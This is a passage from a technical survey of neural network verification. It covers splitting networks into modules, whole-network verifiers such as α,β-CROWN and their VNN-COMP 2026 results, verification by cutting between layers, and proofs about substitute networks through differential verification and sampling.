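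Replacing a module is closer to repair. With the highest-score rule, replacing one module can only move inputs into or out of that module's class, since the other scores stay the same. It can still cause errors, because the new module may score highest on inputs that belong to other classes. Pan and Rajan replaced modules from networks with one hidden layer, one at a time, with modules from more accurate networks with four hidden layers. Accuracy improved in only 10 of 40 cases and fell by 0.76 points on average. One likely reason is that the new module's scores weren't comparable with those of the remaining modules.

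Replacement worked better when the original module had an obvious fault. Pan and Rajan trained a digit network with 500 examples of the digit 5 and 6,000 of each of the other digits. Replacing its module for 5 with one from another network raised overall accuracy from 96.82% to 98.66%.

They also recreated a failure of Google Photos, which had labeled a Black woman as a gorilla. They trained a network on 202 classes, including people and gorillas, cut it into modules and replaced the gorilla module. Overall accuracy rose from 26.0% to 27.2% when the new module came from a network with more training, and fell to 25.0% when it came from a network trained only on people and gorillas. They didn't report how often the modules confused people with gorillas, so the test doesn't show whether replacement fixed the problem.

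### Smaller modules and modular training

Later researchers tried to make modules smaller. In *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021) left the original weights unchanged and trained a mask for each class to select which weights to keep. They also added a small trained layer that turns the remaining outputs into a yes-or-no answer. Their modules kept 10% of the weights. On eight networks that classify digits or clothing, the recombined modules were more accurate than Pan and Rajan's final version on two, equally accurate on one and less accurate on five. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.12 points, which may be acceptable for modules this small.

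Other methods change how the network learns, so that it comes apart more easily afterward. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) presents a method that identifies the weights needed for each class during training. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, describe a method called MODA, which needs no masks. MODA adds three penalties to the usual training loss:

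- The affinity penalty falls when images of the same class activate similar neurons.
- The dispersion penalty falls when images of different classes activate different neurons.
- The compactness penalty falls when each image produces less activation overall.

The first two use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of neuron values. If two neurons have the values (3, 0) for one image and (6, 0) for another, the similarity is 1, because the same neuron is on in both cases. The values (3, 0) and (0, 2) have a similarity of 0. After training, MODA builds each class's module from the neurons that are on for at least 90% of that class's training images.

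Ngo and colleagues tested MODA on three architectures and five data sets. Before they cut the networks up, those trained with MODA had an average accuracy of 83.7%, compared with 83.9% for ordinary training, and took 33% longer to train. They then combined modules, without retraining, to build networks for many subsets of the classes. The table gives average results for the VGG16 architecture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. GradSplitter and INCITE cut up networks that were trained in the ordinary way.

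| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Share of weights in each module, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary training | 95.2% | 78.2% | 100% |
| MODA | 94.5% | 78.2% | 2.7% |
| *Modularizing while Training* | 47.9% | 6.8% | 52.2% |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 47.3% | 58.7% |
| INCITE | 73.8% | 39.0% | 52.0% |

The comparison puts *Modularizing while Training* at a disadvantage, because its method normally retrains the combined network. The size of MODA's modules also depends on the architecture and the data. On two 100-class subsets of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, each ResNet18 module kept 98% or 99% of the weights, so the method barely divided the network, although accuracy stayed high.

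MODA also includes its own method for replacing a module. Ngo and colleagues trained a weak network on six classes and a stronger network on five, with one class in common. They replaced the weak network's score for the shared class with the score from the stronger network's module. Then they trained a small calibration layer to make the scores comparable, leaving all other weights unchanged. Accuracy on the shared class improved in 38 of 40 cases, by 12.04 points on average, and average accuracy on the other classes rose by 3.52 points. An earlier method without calibration improved the shared class in only 16 cases. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, especially since half of the weak networks had been trained too briefly.

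Calibration complicates verification because each calibrated score is a weighted sum of all the original scores and therefore depends on both the weak network and the new module. A verifier can no longer check each classifier alone, and the decoupled test loses its main advantage.

### Whether the classifiers are easier to verify

No published study appears to have formally verified a one-vs-all set of neural networks and compared the result with the multi-class original. Cohen and Strichman proposed one-vs-all for repair but didn't try it. Kingetsu and colleagues expected small modules to be easier to verify but did not run a verifier. Lee and colleagues write that decomposition makes verification more efficient, but they leave testing this to future work. They mainly measure how well modules match the original network near its decision boundaries.

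The published module sizes suggest that any benefit will vary widely. In the nine cases where Pan and Rajan's modules matched or exceeded the original network's accuracy, about 34% of the connections were inactive on average. Ten such modules together have more than six times as many active connections as the original, and even two together have more. The coupled test would therefore probably be harder than verifying the original network, though the decoupled test might still be easier.

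MODA's modules have far fewer weights, but how hard a network is to verify depends more on its number of undecided ReLUs. On CIFAR-10, the VGG16 modules shared more than 99% of the weights in the first three convolutional layers. Those layers have few weights but many neurons, because they apply each set of weights at every position in the image. In the standard VGG16 for images of this size, they contain about 164,000 of the network's 285,000 ReLUs. A module with 2.7% of the weights could therefore have more than half of the ReLUs.

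Ngo and colleagues merge the modules into one network and include each shared neuron only once. Suppose modules A and B share a neuron s, which receives a value p from a neuron found only in A and a value q from a neuron found only in B. In module A alone, s outputs max(0, p), but in the merged network it can output max(0, p + q), so a proof about module A alone would not apply to the merged network. Running the modules separately would keep the proof valid, but the system would have to compute the shared early layers once for every class.

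## The case for keeping the network whole, or cutting it only between layers

When MODA's modules share neurons, a proof about one module may not apply to the merged network. Verifying the whole deployed network avoids this problem. Many researchers have therefore left the network intact and built faster verifiers, and some queries that once took days now take seconds. Bounding networks and input splitting also give proofs about the deployed network, so keeping the network whole has this advantage only over methods that replace it.

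### How α,β-CROWN bounds a network

The leading whole-network verifier is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Its developers say that it combines branch-and-bound with linear bounds computed on a graphics processor (GPU), in the competition report *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

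Interval arithmetic gives each neuron a range of numbers. α,β-CROWN instead places each undecided neuron between two straight lines. If the neuron's weighted sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then for any α between 0 and 1,

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The verifier starts at the output and works backward, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line, until it has a linear formula in the inputs that bounds the output. It can then find the formula's extreme value by setting each input to one end of its range.

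For the small network y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1, the lines that bound the two terms from above are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1, so y is at most 1, which is its true maximum. Interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 2, and needed a split to prove that y is at most 1.5. The lines give a tighter bound because both are written in terms of x, which cancels when they are added.

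With slopes α₁ and α₂, y is at least (α₁ − α₂)x. Slopes of 1 and 0 give a lower bound of −1, while any two equal slopes give 0, the true minimum. α,β-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step adjustment like the one used in training. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound is still valid if the ascent stops early, though looser.

If the bound is still too loose, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and treats its on and off cases separately. Suppose the neuron has z = x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the verifier is computing a lower bound on x₁ + x₂ in the "on" case. The minimum over the whole box is −2, but z can't be negative in this case. Subtracting βz, for some β ≥ 0, can therefore only lower the value, so the minimum of (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂) over the box is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the bound is 0. This lets the verifier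 use a slanted constraint without solving a linear program, and a GPU can process many such cases at once.

*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) reduces the number of cases. A verifier minimizing an output doesn't need to split a last-layer neuron whose outgoing weight is positive, because minimizing already pushes that neuron's value down to the larger of 0 and z. Only neurons with negative weights need two cases, which saves about half the splits in that layer. The verifier treats each earlier layer in turn as if it were the last, and uses the tighter bounds to settle neurons in later layers. The paper reports timeout rates up to 40% lower than those of β-CROWN, one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN, but this isn't a comparison with the full 2026 tool.

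### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers, 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the queries (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

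| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

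The overall share is slightly inflated because almost a third of the queries concern the tiny sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the other queries. The people who propose the benchmarks also choose the queries, so the figure doesn't predict how often a verifier would succeed on a new network.

Progress on ACAS Xu is easier to judge, because the networks and properties have stayed the same since 2017. Katz and colleagues' original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2019, merging neurons brought the median time for the collision-avoidance queries down to 1,045 seconds. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN took 0.3 to 2.5 seconds on each of the first queries in the published results, plus about 5.6 seconds to start up. The difference is large, though some of it comes from GPUs, and nobody ran merging on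 the 2026 hardware.

However, whole-network verifiers have adopted region-by-region checking, so their success is only partial evidence against decomposition. PyRAT, another of the three verifiers that solved every ACAS Xu query, for example, splits the input ranges of small networks.

The VGG16 result also needs careful interpretation, because its queries range from changing one pixel to changing all of them, and changing one pixel leaves most neurons in the early layers unchanged. The transformers have about 1,800 times fewer parameters than VGG16, but α,β-CROWN solved a smaller share of their queries. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. However, ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, and the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed most of the queries with known counterexamples, which could have exposed a false proof.

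Rounding means that even a whole-network proof may not match the deployed network exactly. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to a property's threshold can appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network. Verifiers also have bugs. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong or unsupported answer in the main track, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94.

Verifying a single network sometimes requires training one first. One benchmark comes from a database system that uses a tree of small networks, in which the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Verifiers couldn't easily handle this switching, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network instead, but proofs about that network don't apply to the original tree.

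### Training networks to be easier to verify

Engineers can also make verification easier during training. A common method computes interval bounds for each training image and penalizes the network when the bounds can't rule out a wrong class. This favors weights that give tight bounds and few undecided neurons, but leaves the network less freedom to fit the data. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained this way. One CIFAR-10 network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, was 83.5% accurate, and α,β-CROWN proved that it classified 66.0% of test images correctly and robustly. When the same architecture was trained for changes of up to 8/255, the two figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ngo and colleagues' VGG16, which had ordinary training, reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The architectures differ, so the gap doesn't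 show exactly how much accuracy is lost by training for verification, but the loss is clearly large.

These networks can still be hard to verify. A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its proven share was only 60.3%. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. The wider network's true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 74.6%, while the narrower one's is at most 72.6%, so these results don't show which is more robust.

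If an engineer trains a network from scratch to be easy to verify, the proof applies directly to the deployed network. Retraining a network already in use produces a different network, which, like any other replacement, may not behave like the original.

### Running out of memory

A whole-network verifier has to keep bounds for every layer in memory, and GPU memory is limited. When the verifier works backward, it needs a coefficient for every pair of neurons that its formulas connect. For two layers of 16,000 neurons each, a full table has 256 million coefficients and takes up about a gigabyte. Verifiers avoid storing many of these coefficients, but memory use still grows with the network's width and depth.

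Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, tested how large a network the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could process on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. They trained ResNet image classifiers, which consist of repeated blocks of layers, and varied the number of blocks. Both verifiers could process networks with up to nine blocks, but with 12 blocks they ran out of memory on all ten properties. Moving the work to the computer's main processor and its 128 GB of memory didn't help, because either the operating system stopped the verifiers or a single pass through the network took more than 30 minutes.

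The limit depends on the query as well as the network. In VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN solved the VGG16 queries on a GPU that also had 24 GB of memory. The standard VGG16 for images of that size has about 13.6 million ReLUs, compared with about a million neurons in Duong and colleagues' largest ResNet. The VGG16 queries probably left far fewer neurons undecided.

### Cutting between layers

Duong and colleagues' tool, CoVeNN, reduces memory use by cutting the network between layers and verifying one part at a time. It uses assume-guarantee reasoning, which software researchers have applied to large programs for decades. The verifier first proves that, for every allowed input, the first part's output falls within some set B. This guarantee becomes the assumption for the second part, where the verifier has to prove that every point in B leads to an acceptable final output. Together, the two proofs establish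 the property for the whole network.

CoVeNN uses a box for B, with a lower and an upper bound for each neuron at the cut. It prefers to cut where few values pass from one part to the next, and to make each part as large as the underlying verifier can handle. It then refines the box in three steps if the first attempt fails:

1. It searches for inputs that push the first part's outputs as low and as high as possible. This gives a small box, which probably misses some outputs.
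2. It picks a box between the small one and the original, and asks the verifier to prove that no output lies outside it.
3. If the verifier can prove only looser bounds, CoVeNN uses those.

In Duong and colleagues' example, two neurons lie at the cut. Their initial bounds, −5 to 5 and −10 to 10, are too loose to prove the property. The search finds values only from −2 to 2 and from −4 to 4. CoVeNN then tries bounds of −3 to 3 and −5 to 5, but the verifier can prove only the wider bounds of −4 to 4 and −7 to 7. These are still tight enough for the second part.

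CoVeNN is sound if the underlying verifier is, since it relies only on bounds the verifier has proved. It isn't complete, and it never reports a counterexample, because a point in the box that breaks the property may not be an output the first part can produce.

Duong and colleagues tested it on 140 robustness properties, with a limit of one hour each. Besides the ResNets, they used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and then reconstruct it. The table shows how many of each network's 20 properties the tools proved.

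| Network | Layers | Neurons | α,β-CROWN alone | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 43,000 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 18 |
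| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| All | | | 11 | 14 | 59 | 95 |

CoVeNN proved almost seven times as many properties as the better of the two verifiers did alone, and its average memory use stayed within the 24 GB. It made few cuts, dividing even the 110-layer network into only three parts.

Most of the gain comes from networks on which neither verifier proved anything on its own. On the six-block ResNet, which fits in memory whole, CoVeNN proved the same number of properties as the verifier it uses. Duong and colleagues looked for problems that existing tools couldn't handle, so a GPU with more memory could shrink CoVeNN's lead considerably. They also didn't tune α,β-CROWN as its developers do for competitions, and α,β-CROWN doesn't fully support one type of layer in the VAEs.

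Without refinement, CoVeNN with NeuralSAT proved 45 properties instead of 95. It lost 41 on the VAEs, nine on the 18-block ResNet and none on the other ResNets. Refining more neurons doesn't always help, because each new bound takes time to prove. CoVeNN proved 83 properties when it refined 64 neurons per round, 95 with 128 and at most 92 with 256.

### What a box between layers loses

Like interval arithmetic, a box gives the range of each neuron's values but not which values occur together. If we cut the small network just after its hidden neurons a and b, again with x between −1 and 1, we can prove from the box for a and b only that y is at most 2, whereas linear bounds on the whole network gave an upper bound of 1.

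Refining the box can't fix this. Each neuron can reach 1, so the box is already as small as possible, yet it contains the point (1, 1), which no input produces. Adding the constraint a + b ≤ 1 would solve the problem, but 16,000 neurons at the cut form about 128 million pairs that might need such a constraint, which would bring back the memory problem. CoVeNN favors narrow cuts, which helps because a cut with fewer neurons loses fewer relationships between them. Splitting the inputs first would also work, as it did for interval bounds.

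### Comparing the total work

The total work for any of these approaches is the number of pieces times the work per piece, plus the work of joining the results. To compare them, suppose a network has 40 undecided ReLUs and the verifier has to check every on/off pattern. The piece sizes below are assumptions chosen to show how the totals vary.

| Approach | Pieces | Patterns to check | Joining the results |
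|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | One, with 40 undecided ReLUs | 1.1 trillion | Nothing |
| Bounding network | Three rounds, with 10, 20 and 30 | 1.1 billion | Run the original on each counterexample |
| Input regions | 32 regions, with 30 each | 34 billion | Check that the regions cover every input |
| Separate network per region | 32 networks, with 20 each | 34 million | Check the selector, the borders and the handovers |
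| One-vs-all, each classifier alone | Ten classifiers, with 20 each | 10 million | Compare score ranges, which may overlap |
| Cut between layers | Two parts, with 20 each and 100 neurons at the cut | 211 million | Included: 200 bounds proved on the first part |

Each of these savings can disappear. If a bounding network needs a fourth round with all 40 undecided ReLUs, it takes slightly more work than the original. Dividing the inputs into 32 regions saves work only if each region has at least six fewer undecided ReLUs than the whole, because 32 is 2⁵ and five fewer would only break even. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels would create 2⁷⁸⁴ regions, so each region would need more than 784 fewer undecided ReLUs. With a cut between layers, a loose box leaves more neurons undecided in the second part, and 20 extra ones would bring the total back above a trillion.

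The approaches that replace the original network have the two smallest totals, partly because the table leaves out the work of showing that the new networks behave like the old one.

In practice, verifiers check only a tiny fraction of the activation patterns, so tight bounds can matter more than the number of pieces. Bounding the whole network also keeps relationships between neurons that some decompositions discard. If a network fits in memory, it therefore makes sense to run a modern verifier on all of it first, and to split inputs or neurons only where the bounds are too loose. Cutting between layers is worthwhile when the network doesn't fit.

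### The distance from language models

VGG16, with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, about 1,300 times as many. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion, or about 7,200 times as many as VGG16, though it uses only around 32 billion of them for any one token (a word or part of a word). Leading American companies generally don't publish the sizes of their newest models.

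Architecture widens the gap, because language models are transformers, which multiply values computed from the input by one another and so aren't piecewise linear. The networks in the competition's dedicated transformer benchmark were simplified by their designers to make verification feasible. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many parameters.

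*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a larger transformer, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its method tries to show that the predicted next token stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the input. For changes of up to 0.002, it succeeded on 40% of 50 samples. But the method relies on a safety factor of 2, which is supported only by random tests and attacks that found no false guarantees. Such tests can miss counterexamples, so these results are weaker than proofs.

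The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP avoid the problem of size by leaving the language model out of the proof. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons classifies the list, for example to detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks this small network on boxes drawn around several rewordings of a sentence. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries, but in 662 of them it found a point in the box that the network misclassified. The other 418 proofs cover only the points inside each box, and a new rewording of the same sentence could fall outside it.

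## Whether a proof about a trained substitute holds for the original

When a network is too large to verify, an engineer can train a smaller one to imitate it and verify that instead. Unlike a bounding network, whose output is never below the original's, a trained substitute can err in either direction by an unknown amount. A proof about the substitute therefore doesn't establish anything about the original until someone bounds the difference between the two.

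Engineers usually make substitutes by distillation, pruning or quantization. Distillation trains a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of the original, the "teacher". Pruning deletes weights or neurons, often followed by further training. Quantization rounds the weights so they take up less memory.

### Why agreement on test data is not enough

In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019), Shriver, Xu and colleagues used distillation to make networks easier to verify. Their tool, R4V, removes or shrinks layers and trains the resulting network to match the original. They applied it to DAVE-2, which computes steering angles from camera images, and checked each version with the verifier Neurify.

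| Version of DAVE-2 | Neurons | Average time per property | Mean squared difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82,669 | 20,000 s, without an answer | – |
| Lightly reduced | 74,045 | 5,000 s | 0.008 |
| Heavily reduced | 161 | 30 s | 0.062 |

The average difference can be small even when the difference on one image is large. Over 1,000 images, a mean squared difference of 0.008 could come from 999 perfect matches and one image on which the two outputs differ by 2.8.

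Two classifiers that agree on an image can also disagree on images very close to it. In *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023) give the example of a handwritten 3 that a teacher and its student both classified correctly, with similarly high confidence. After a small change to the pixels, the teacher still classified it as a 3, but the student classified it as an 8. After another small change, both classified it as a 3 but with very different confidence. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) explains why this can happen even if the student matches its teacher on every training image. Ordinary distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs at those images, but not how quickly the outputs change as the pixels change.

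### When a margin carries over

Let f be the original and g the substitute, and suppose that each class score differs by at most δ between them, everywhere in a region. If a verifier proves that g scores class A above every other class j by more than 2δ, then f also picks A throughout the region. In the worst case, f's score for A is δ lower than g's and its score for j is δ higher, so

f_A(x) − f_j(x) ≥ (g_A(x) − δ) − (g_j(x) + δ) = g_A(x) − g_j(x) − 2δ.

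If the substitute's margin is 0.5, a δ of 0.2 is small enough, because the original keeps a margin of at least 0.1. A δ of 0.3 is too large, because the substitute might score the two classes 1.0 and 0.5 while the original scores them 0.7 and 0.8, which reverses their order.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, state this rule for pruned networks. They also apply it to failures. If a wrong class scores more than 2δ above A on the substitute, the original gets that input wrong too. Properties that limit a single output need a margin of only δ, so to show that the original's output is at most c, it is enough to prove that the substitute's is at most c − δ.

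The rule can be stricter than necessary. If every score of the substitute is 0.3 too high, δ is 0.3, yet the two networks always pick the same class. Bounding the difference between the two networks' margins, instead of between their individual scores, would avoid this.

### Finding δ

Tests can show that δ is large but not that it is small. Lamb and colleagues used an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image to increase the difference between the teacher's and student's confidences. The largest difference it finds is a lower bound on δ, but applying the rule requires an upper bound.

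If the number of possible inputs is small, a program can compare the two networks on all of them. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses this approach for small parts of language models that are hard to translate into logic. It checks that a simpler surrogate gives the same answer as the original part on every input in a finite set, then proves that a readable program matches the surrogate on the same set. If both checks are exhaustive, the proof also holds exactly for the original part on that set. But exhaustive checking quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token inputs.

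For continuous inputs, the simplest method is to bound each network's output separately and take the largest difference between a value in one range and a value in the other. Lamb and colleagues calculate their guaranteed upper bound this way. This bound can be very loose. If the teacher and student are identical and their confidence in a class ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, the method gives a δ of 0.3 even though the true difference is zero.

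A δ calculated from the two networks' separate output ranges also can't prove anything new about the original. As with raising the threshold for a merged network, the calculation needs an upper bound on the original's output, and that bound already proves the property. For example, if the original's output lies between 0 and 4 and the substitute's between 1 and 3, δ is 3. Any upper limit proved for the substitute is at least 1, so adding δ gives a limit of at least 4 for the original, which was already known. The same argument applies to class margins. A substitute can therefore help only if δ comes from comparing the networks more closely.

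### Tracking both networks together

Differential verification, which *ReluDiff* (2020) applied to neural networks, bounds the difference between matching neurons at every layer. Suppose a connection has weight w in the original and w′ in the substitute. The difference between the values it passes on is

w × (difference so far) + (w − w′) × (the substitute's value).

If the weights are nearly equal, the second term is small. The ReLU that follows can't increase the difference, and removes it if both neurons are off.

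For example, suppose both networks compute h = max(0, x) for x between −2 and 2, and the original outputs h while the substitute outputs 0.9h. Bounding each output separately gives ranges of 0 to 2 and 0 to 1.8, which allow a gap of up to 2. Differential verification tracks the difference between the networks, which is zero at the hidden neuron and 0.1h at the output. Since h is at most 2, δ is 0.2.

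*NeuroDiff* (2020) improved the approximation of the ReLUs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeryDiff, which uses zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. For example, if a neuron's value is 1 + e in the original and 0.9 + 0.9e in the substitute, with the same variable e, the difference is 0.1 + 0.1e, which lies between 0 and 0.2. VeryDiff keeps one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the input region in half. On digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many queries when it tracked the difference as when it didn't.

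The method needs neurons that match across the two networks, so VeryDiff requires both to have the same number of layers, though it can pad a narrower layer with zeros. The method therefore works for pruned and quantized networks, but not for distilled networks with fewer layers, such as R4V's versions of DAVE-2.

### Similar scores and the same class

Two networks are ε-equivalent on a region if their outputs differ by less than ε everywhere in it. The transfer rule can use this ε as its δ. For a classifier, an engineer may care only that both networks always pick the same class, which researchers call top-1 equivalence. If it holds, a robustness proof for the substitute also holds for the original, whatever the margin.

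Two networks can have close scores without choosing the same class, and the reverse is also true. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 are close to scores of 0.49 and 0.51, but the highest-scoring class changes. Doubling every score keeps the same class highest but may change the scores a lot.

Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences doesn't help to prove top-1 equivalence and slows the verifier down. When the original network's top two scores are almost tied, a tiny difference could reverse their order, so a bound on the difference is rarely enough to prove equivalence. Top-1 equivalence is also unlikely to hold over a large region, since pruning almost always moves the boundaries between classes a little.

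They therefore proposed a weaker property, which requires the substitute to pick the same class only where the original is confident. Many classifiers convert their scores into confidences that add up to 1. If the top class has a confidence of at least 0.9, its score is higher than every other class's by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. By the 2δ rule, the two networks then pick the same class if their scores for each class differ by less than 1.1.

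This property also means that part of a proof about the substitute holds for the original. Suppose the substitute provably picks class A throughout a region. The original must pick the same class as the substitute wherever its own confidence is at least 0.9, so in that region it can pick another class only with confidence below 0.9.

### How hard the comparison is

In the worst case, comparing two networks is as hard as verifying one. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. The problem includes ordinary verification as a special case, because if the second network always outputs zero, the question is whether the first network's output stays between −ε and ε. The 2024 paper proved the same for top-1 equivalence and showed that the version with confidences is at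 least as hard.

Similar networks can be much easier to compare in practice. The table shows how many equivalences VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN proved. α,β-CROWN doesn't track differences, so it has to treat the two networks as one large network.

| Networks | Property | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Median speedup of VeryDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Similar scores | 150 | 121 | 15 times |
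| Digit classifiers | Similar scores | 352 | 175 | 517 times |
| Particle classifiers | Same class when confident | 77 | 18 | 325 times |

The speedups cover only queries that both tools solved. Teuber and colleagues warn that the speedup on the digit classifiers may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time there on one optional step. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples on the digit classifiers than VeryDiff did (110 versus 62).

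Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, adapted the method to compare a single network's outputs on two nearby inputs. Their tool, TwoSafe, tries to prove that nowhere in a large region can a small change to an input turn one confident classification into a different one. TwoSafe splits the region into pieces that overlap slightly, because a clean cut at 0.5 would separate nearby inputs such as 0.499 and 0.501.

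The previous method had handled up to 15 ReLUs. For the smallest input changes tested, TwoSafe took 6 to 12 seconds on an activity-recognition network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs. On part of the input space of an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, it took between 146 and 6,914 seconds, depending on how much confidence the property required. On a particle classifier with only 80 ReLUs, it ran out of time after two hours at the two lowest confidence levels. A network's size alone therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. Training had pushed many of the activity-recognition network's weights toward zero, which probably made it easier.

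### Whether the detour saves work

A substitute doesn't necessarily make the original easier to verify, even though VeryDiff beats a general verifier at comparing two similar networks. VeryDiff has to compute bounds for the original too, so the original must already be small enough for a verifier to process. The networks in these studies have at most a few thousand ReLUs. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN verified properties of VGG16, which has millions of ReLUs, and settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries directly.

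The substitute also has to be both close to the original and easier to verify, and these requirements conflict. A near copy has a small δ but saves little verification work. Quantization, for example, usually leaves the number of ReLUs unchanged. Making the substitute much smaller makes it easier to verify, but δ is then likely to be large and hard to bound. Teuber and colleagues note that the advantage of tracking differences may shrink as the two networks' weights move further apart.

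No published study appears to have compared the total time needed to verify the substitute and bound δ with the time needed to verify the original directly. The existing evidence suggests that the indirect route rarely saves time. Differential verification is more promising in the opposite direction, where an engineer verifies the original once and then bounds its difference from each compressed version. The 2δ rule applies equally well in that direction.

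### What random samples can guarantee

Sampling avoids the problem of size because it only requires running the networks. Suppose two classifiers agree on 10,000 inputs drawn independently at random. If they disagree on a share p of all inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in the sample is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so we have 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is no higher than that. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million samples without a disagreement.

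Random sampling gives little assurance about an input chosen by an attacker. If the networks disagree on 0.01% of inputs, 10,000 random samples have a 37% chance of missing every disagreement, but an attacker can search for one. Random samples also leave large gaps when a network has many inputs. In a box around a 784-pixel image, the part where every pixel is brighter than in the original takes up about one part in 10²³⁶ of the volume, so no realistic number of uniform samples would reach it.

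*Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepPAC, which builds a very simple substitute from samples. It runs the network on random inputs near an image and fits a linear formula to the scores, with an error margin. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with a chosen level of confidence, the formula is accurate to within the margin on all but a chosen small share of the inputs. The margin can then serve as δ except on that share, where an attacker could still find an input. Because DeepPAC uses only the network's inputs and outputs, its developers could test it on 20 networks, including classifiers for the large ImageNet photograph collection.

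Li, Song and Li (2026) argue in *SimCert* that a guarantee for most inputs is often more useful than one for all of them. A worst-case check rejects a compressed network whether it differs too much from the original on 0.5% of inputs or on 10%. SimCert uses differential verification to put linear bounds on the difference, then calculates the share of random inputs for which the difference is guaranteed to stay within the tolerance.

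To do this, SimCert uses a formula that accounts for how much the difference varies. On a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons, it guaranteed similarity for 99.99% of inputs when each pixel could change by up to 0.032 of the brightness range. An older formula gave the same guarantee for changes of up to 0.021. Both formulas can be very loose, though. In one of the paper's examples, the older formula guarantees similarity for 13.9% of inputs and the new one for 23.6%, but the linear bounds directly imply 77.8%.

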